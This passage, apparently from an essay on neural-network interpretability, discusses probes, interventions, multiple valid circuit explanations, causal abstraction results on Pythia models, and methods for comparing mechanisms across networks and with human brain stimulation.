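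Yetman doesn't think good performance on new inputs proves that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar street may have a mental map, or may have turned right at every corner out of habit. Yetman therefore proposes looking inside the system, using probes to test the first two conditions and interventions to test the other two. The Othello network is an example of how this works.

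| Condition | Test | Result in the Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe to read the feature | A probe could tell whether each square was empty, the player's own or the opponent's |
| Exploitability | Use a probe much simpler than the network | A probe that only took weighted sums was enough |
| Behaviour | Change the state and see whether the related behaviour changes | The predicted moves changed |
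| Role | Check that the change fits what the state supposedly represents | After researchers "flipped" a piece in the activations, the moves suited the altered board |

A probe may succeed by detecting something that only accompanies the feature. Yetman discusses probes that distinguished true statements from false ones in the model LLaMA, with accuracies between 72% and 97%. When the researchers added negations to the statements, some of the probes did worse than chance. He points out that the activations still carried some information about whether the original statements were true. But as with the cell that responds to red apples, this doesn't show that the activations represent truth.

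Interventions can miss a cause when there is a backup. If lightning and a kitchen fire would each burn down a house, preventing only one of them won't save it. Researchers can test for backups in a network by running the same input repeatedly and removing different states each time. An intervention may also alter more than one representation, because the same activations can carry several kinds of information. To check, researchers can test whether probes for other features still work after the change.

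Late in a game, almost every empty square is a legal move, and the Othello network often computes a move before it has computed the board position. Anyone who changed the network's representation of the board only at that stage might conclude that the network doesn't use it. Salzman's experiments could have failed similarly if the task had given the monkeys another way to tell the direction.

### Hundreds of explanations for one small network

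In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether full access to a network is enough to find a unique explanation. They trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

There are several ways to compute this. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if at least one is but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either check succeeds.

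| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer but pass through different intermediate states. When both inputs are 1, for instance, the first method's two checks both give 1 and the second method's both give 0. Anderson's argument about mimicry implies that behaviour may not tell us which method a system uses, but we might expect its internal states to make this obvious.

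Méloux and colleagues applied two standard strategies. The first is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when researchers remove everything else, and then work out what each unit in it computes. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations that fitted its activations, or roughly 45,500 in total.

In the second strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for the places in the network that could carry out its steps. They test each candidate by swapping activations, as in the experiment with matching pairs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

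When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one mapping, and none had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

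These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit often still works with an unnecessary connection added, so many of the 85 may be variants of one another. A circuit that works alone may also be only a backup in the full network. But these points don't resolve the disagreement between the two algorithms that both passed every swap, since they describe different intermediate states in the same network.

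Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unnecessary. If two explanations both let an engineer predict and control the network, the engineer may not care which is right. But the difference matters for deciding whether the network represents "both inputs are 1", because only one of the explanations includes that representation.

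Their networks were tiny, and larger ones may be easier to interpret in some respects. Still, researchers have run into the problem without looking for it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two published explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but described incompatible mechanisms. They recommend preferring explanations that are simple, that predict new observations, and that researchers can't easily adjust to fit whatever they find. These criteria are sensible, but different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

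### When any algorithm fits

The second strategy has a deeper problem. To test an algorithm, researchers need a function that translates activations into the algorithm's intermediate states, and they have to decide how complicated this function may be. Researchers call the resulting match between algorithm and network a *causal abstraction*. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

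1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are.
2. Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input disappears.
3. Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the translation identify the input from the activations and work out the intermediate state the algorithm would have for that input. The third ensures that when a researcher changes this state, some set of activations will always make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The translation can therefore perform the computation we wanted to attribute to the network, much as Anderson's second code could imitate the first by translating back and forth.

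The theorem establishes that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible translations on real networks. In the network that compared pairs, the difference between the third layer and the earlier ones disappeared. The score still exceeded 80% in a version with random weights.

Another experiment used Pythia, a family of small language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". In the proposed algorithm, an intermediate state records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, and the answer is the other person. Only the two larger models learned to complete the sentences correctly. But with a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models of every size.

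The obvious reply is to restrict the translation. Most researchers already allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which can perform far less of the computation themselves. In the largest Pythia model tested, which had 410 million weights, the linear score came close to perfect only after full training, and it rose much as the model's own performance did.

But this restriction assumes that networks encode features linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some features in other ways. A linear translation would miss such features, and we may then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't follow the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear encoding, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Even their linear translations sometimes scored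 higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these translations too had learned some of the task.

We have some independent reason to favour linear translations, because the next layer can read linearly encoded information directly. So linear encoding is a good first hypothesis, but several layers together can also use information in other formats.

Another check is to test the translation on new examples. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation scored poorly on sentences with names that were not in its training data, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to find the giver. A good score on new names would be much better evidence that the network itself keeps track of who gives what to whom, though the theorem doesn't rule out a contrived translation that also works on them.

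### Comparing networks without explaining them

We may be able to tell whether two systems work the same way without first knowing how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can examine every such network, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They take a network, find the parts that make no difference to the task, and alter those parts to produce variants that should still work the same way.

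The researchers then compare network A's activations with those of one of its variants and those of network B. A should usually resemble its variant more if the two networks work differently, but should resemble B more about half the time if they work the same way. The researchers make this comparison in both directions and convert the results into a score between 0, when each network always resembles its own variant more, and 1, when they can't tell the other network from a variant.

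Sun and Toneva first tried this where they knew the right answer. They designed six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted the numbers. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01, so the method also seems to detect partial similarity.

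Sun and Toneva then compared Pythia models with versions of GPT-2 on sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and they aren't sure why.

This method comes closer than most to testing whether two systems share a representation in the sense of functional use. But it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so the question of how networks encode features remains. It also depends on correctly identifying which parts don't matter. To apply it to a person, researchers would have to produce variants of that person's brain, which they can't do.

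### The same change in a person and a network

A simpler test would make a similar change in a human brain and a network and compare the errors. Suppose researchers show blurred images to a patient with electrodes over the fusiform gyrus and to a network that can answer questions about pictures, and ask both whether each image shows a face. The change could add the same amount of evidence for a face to every image, or it could make the system half as sensitive to the evidence. The table gives invented percentages of "face" answers for each effect.

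| How face-like the picture is | No change | Evidence added | Sensitivity halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 73% |

The percentages come from 1/(1 + e^−(gx + c)), where x is how face-like the picture is, g is the sensitivity and c is the added evidence. The effect of Salzman's weak current was like that in the third column, while the effect of the stronger current was closer to that in the fourth.

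Other questions would help show what the altered state represents. If it represents only that a face is present, adding evidence should make people see faces in blurred pictures of houses, but they should still recognise a clearly visible friend. If it represents whose face it is, changing it should make people confuse one person with another while still seeing that both are faces. In either case, they should still be able to tell two clear pictures of houses apart. If they couldn't, that would suggest the change had disrupted vision more generally.

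It is hard to define the *same* change in a brain and a network, since milliamperes have no equivalent in a network. Researchers could adjust the strength of the change in each system until it had the same effect in both on one set of blurred pictures, then predict the errors on the other questions without further adjustment. They should also choose which activations to change before they see the patient's errors, because with so many possible interventions, they could probably find one that reproduced almost any pattern.

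Researchers could do all of this in a network now, and part of it in patients, since the mapping procedure already asks patients to compare faces with objects during stimulation. A short set of yes-or-no questions would be more informative than asking whether a face looks strange. Surface electrodes seem more likely to disturb a representation than to push it in a chosen direction, so the fairest comparison might be to add random noise to many of the network's face-responsive activations at once. A human baseline would require several patients.

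Nobody can yet make a patient's brain represent one particular friend instead of another, so researchers can't test the most specific predictions in people. They can get closer in monkeys. In an experiment Cicmil and Krug describe, monkeys sorted pictures into faces and other things. When researchers stimulated face-selective sites, the monkeys chose "face" more often, and the effect was larger at the more selective sites. Researchers could look for both results in a network that did the same sorting task.
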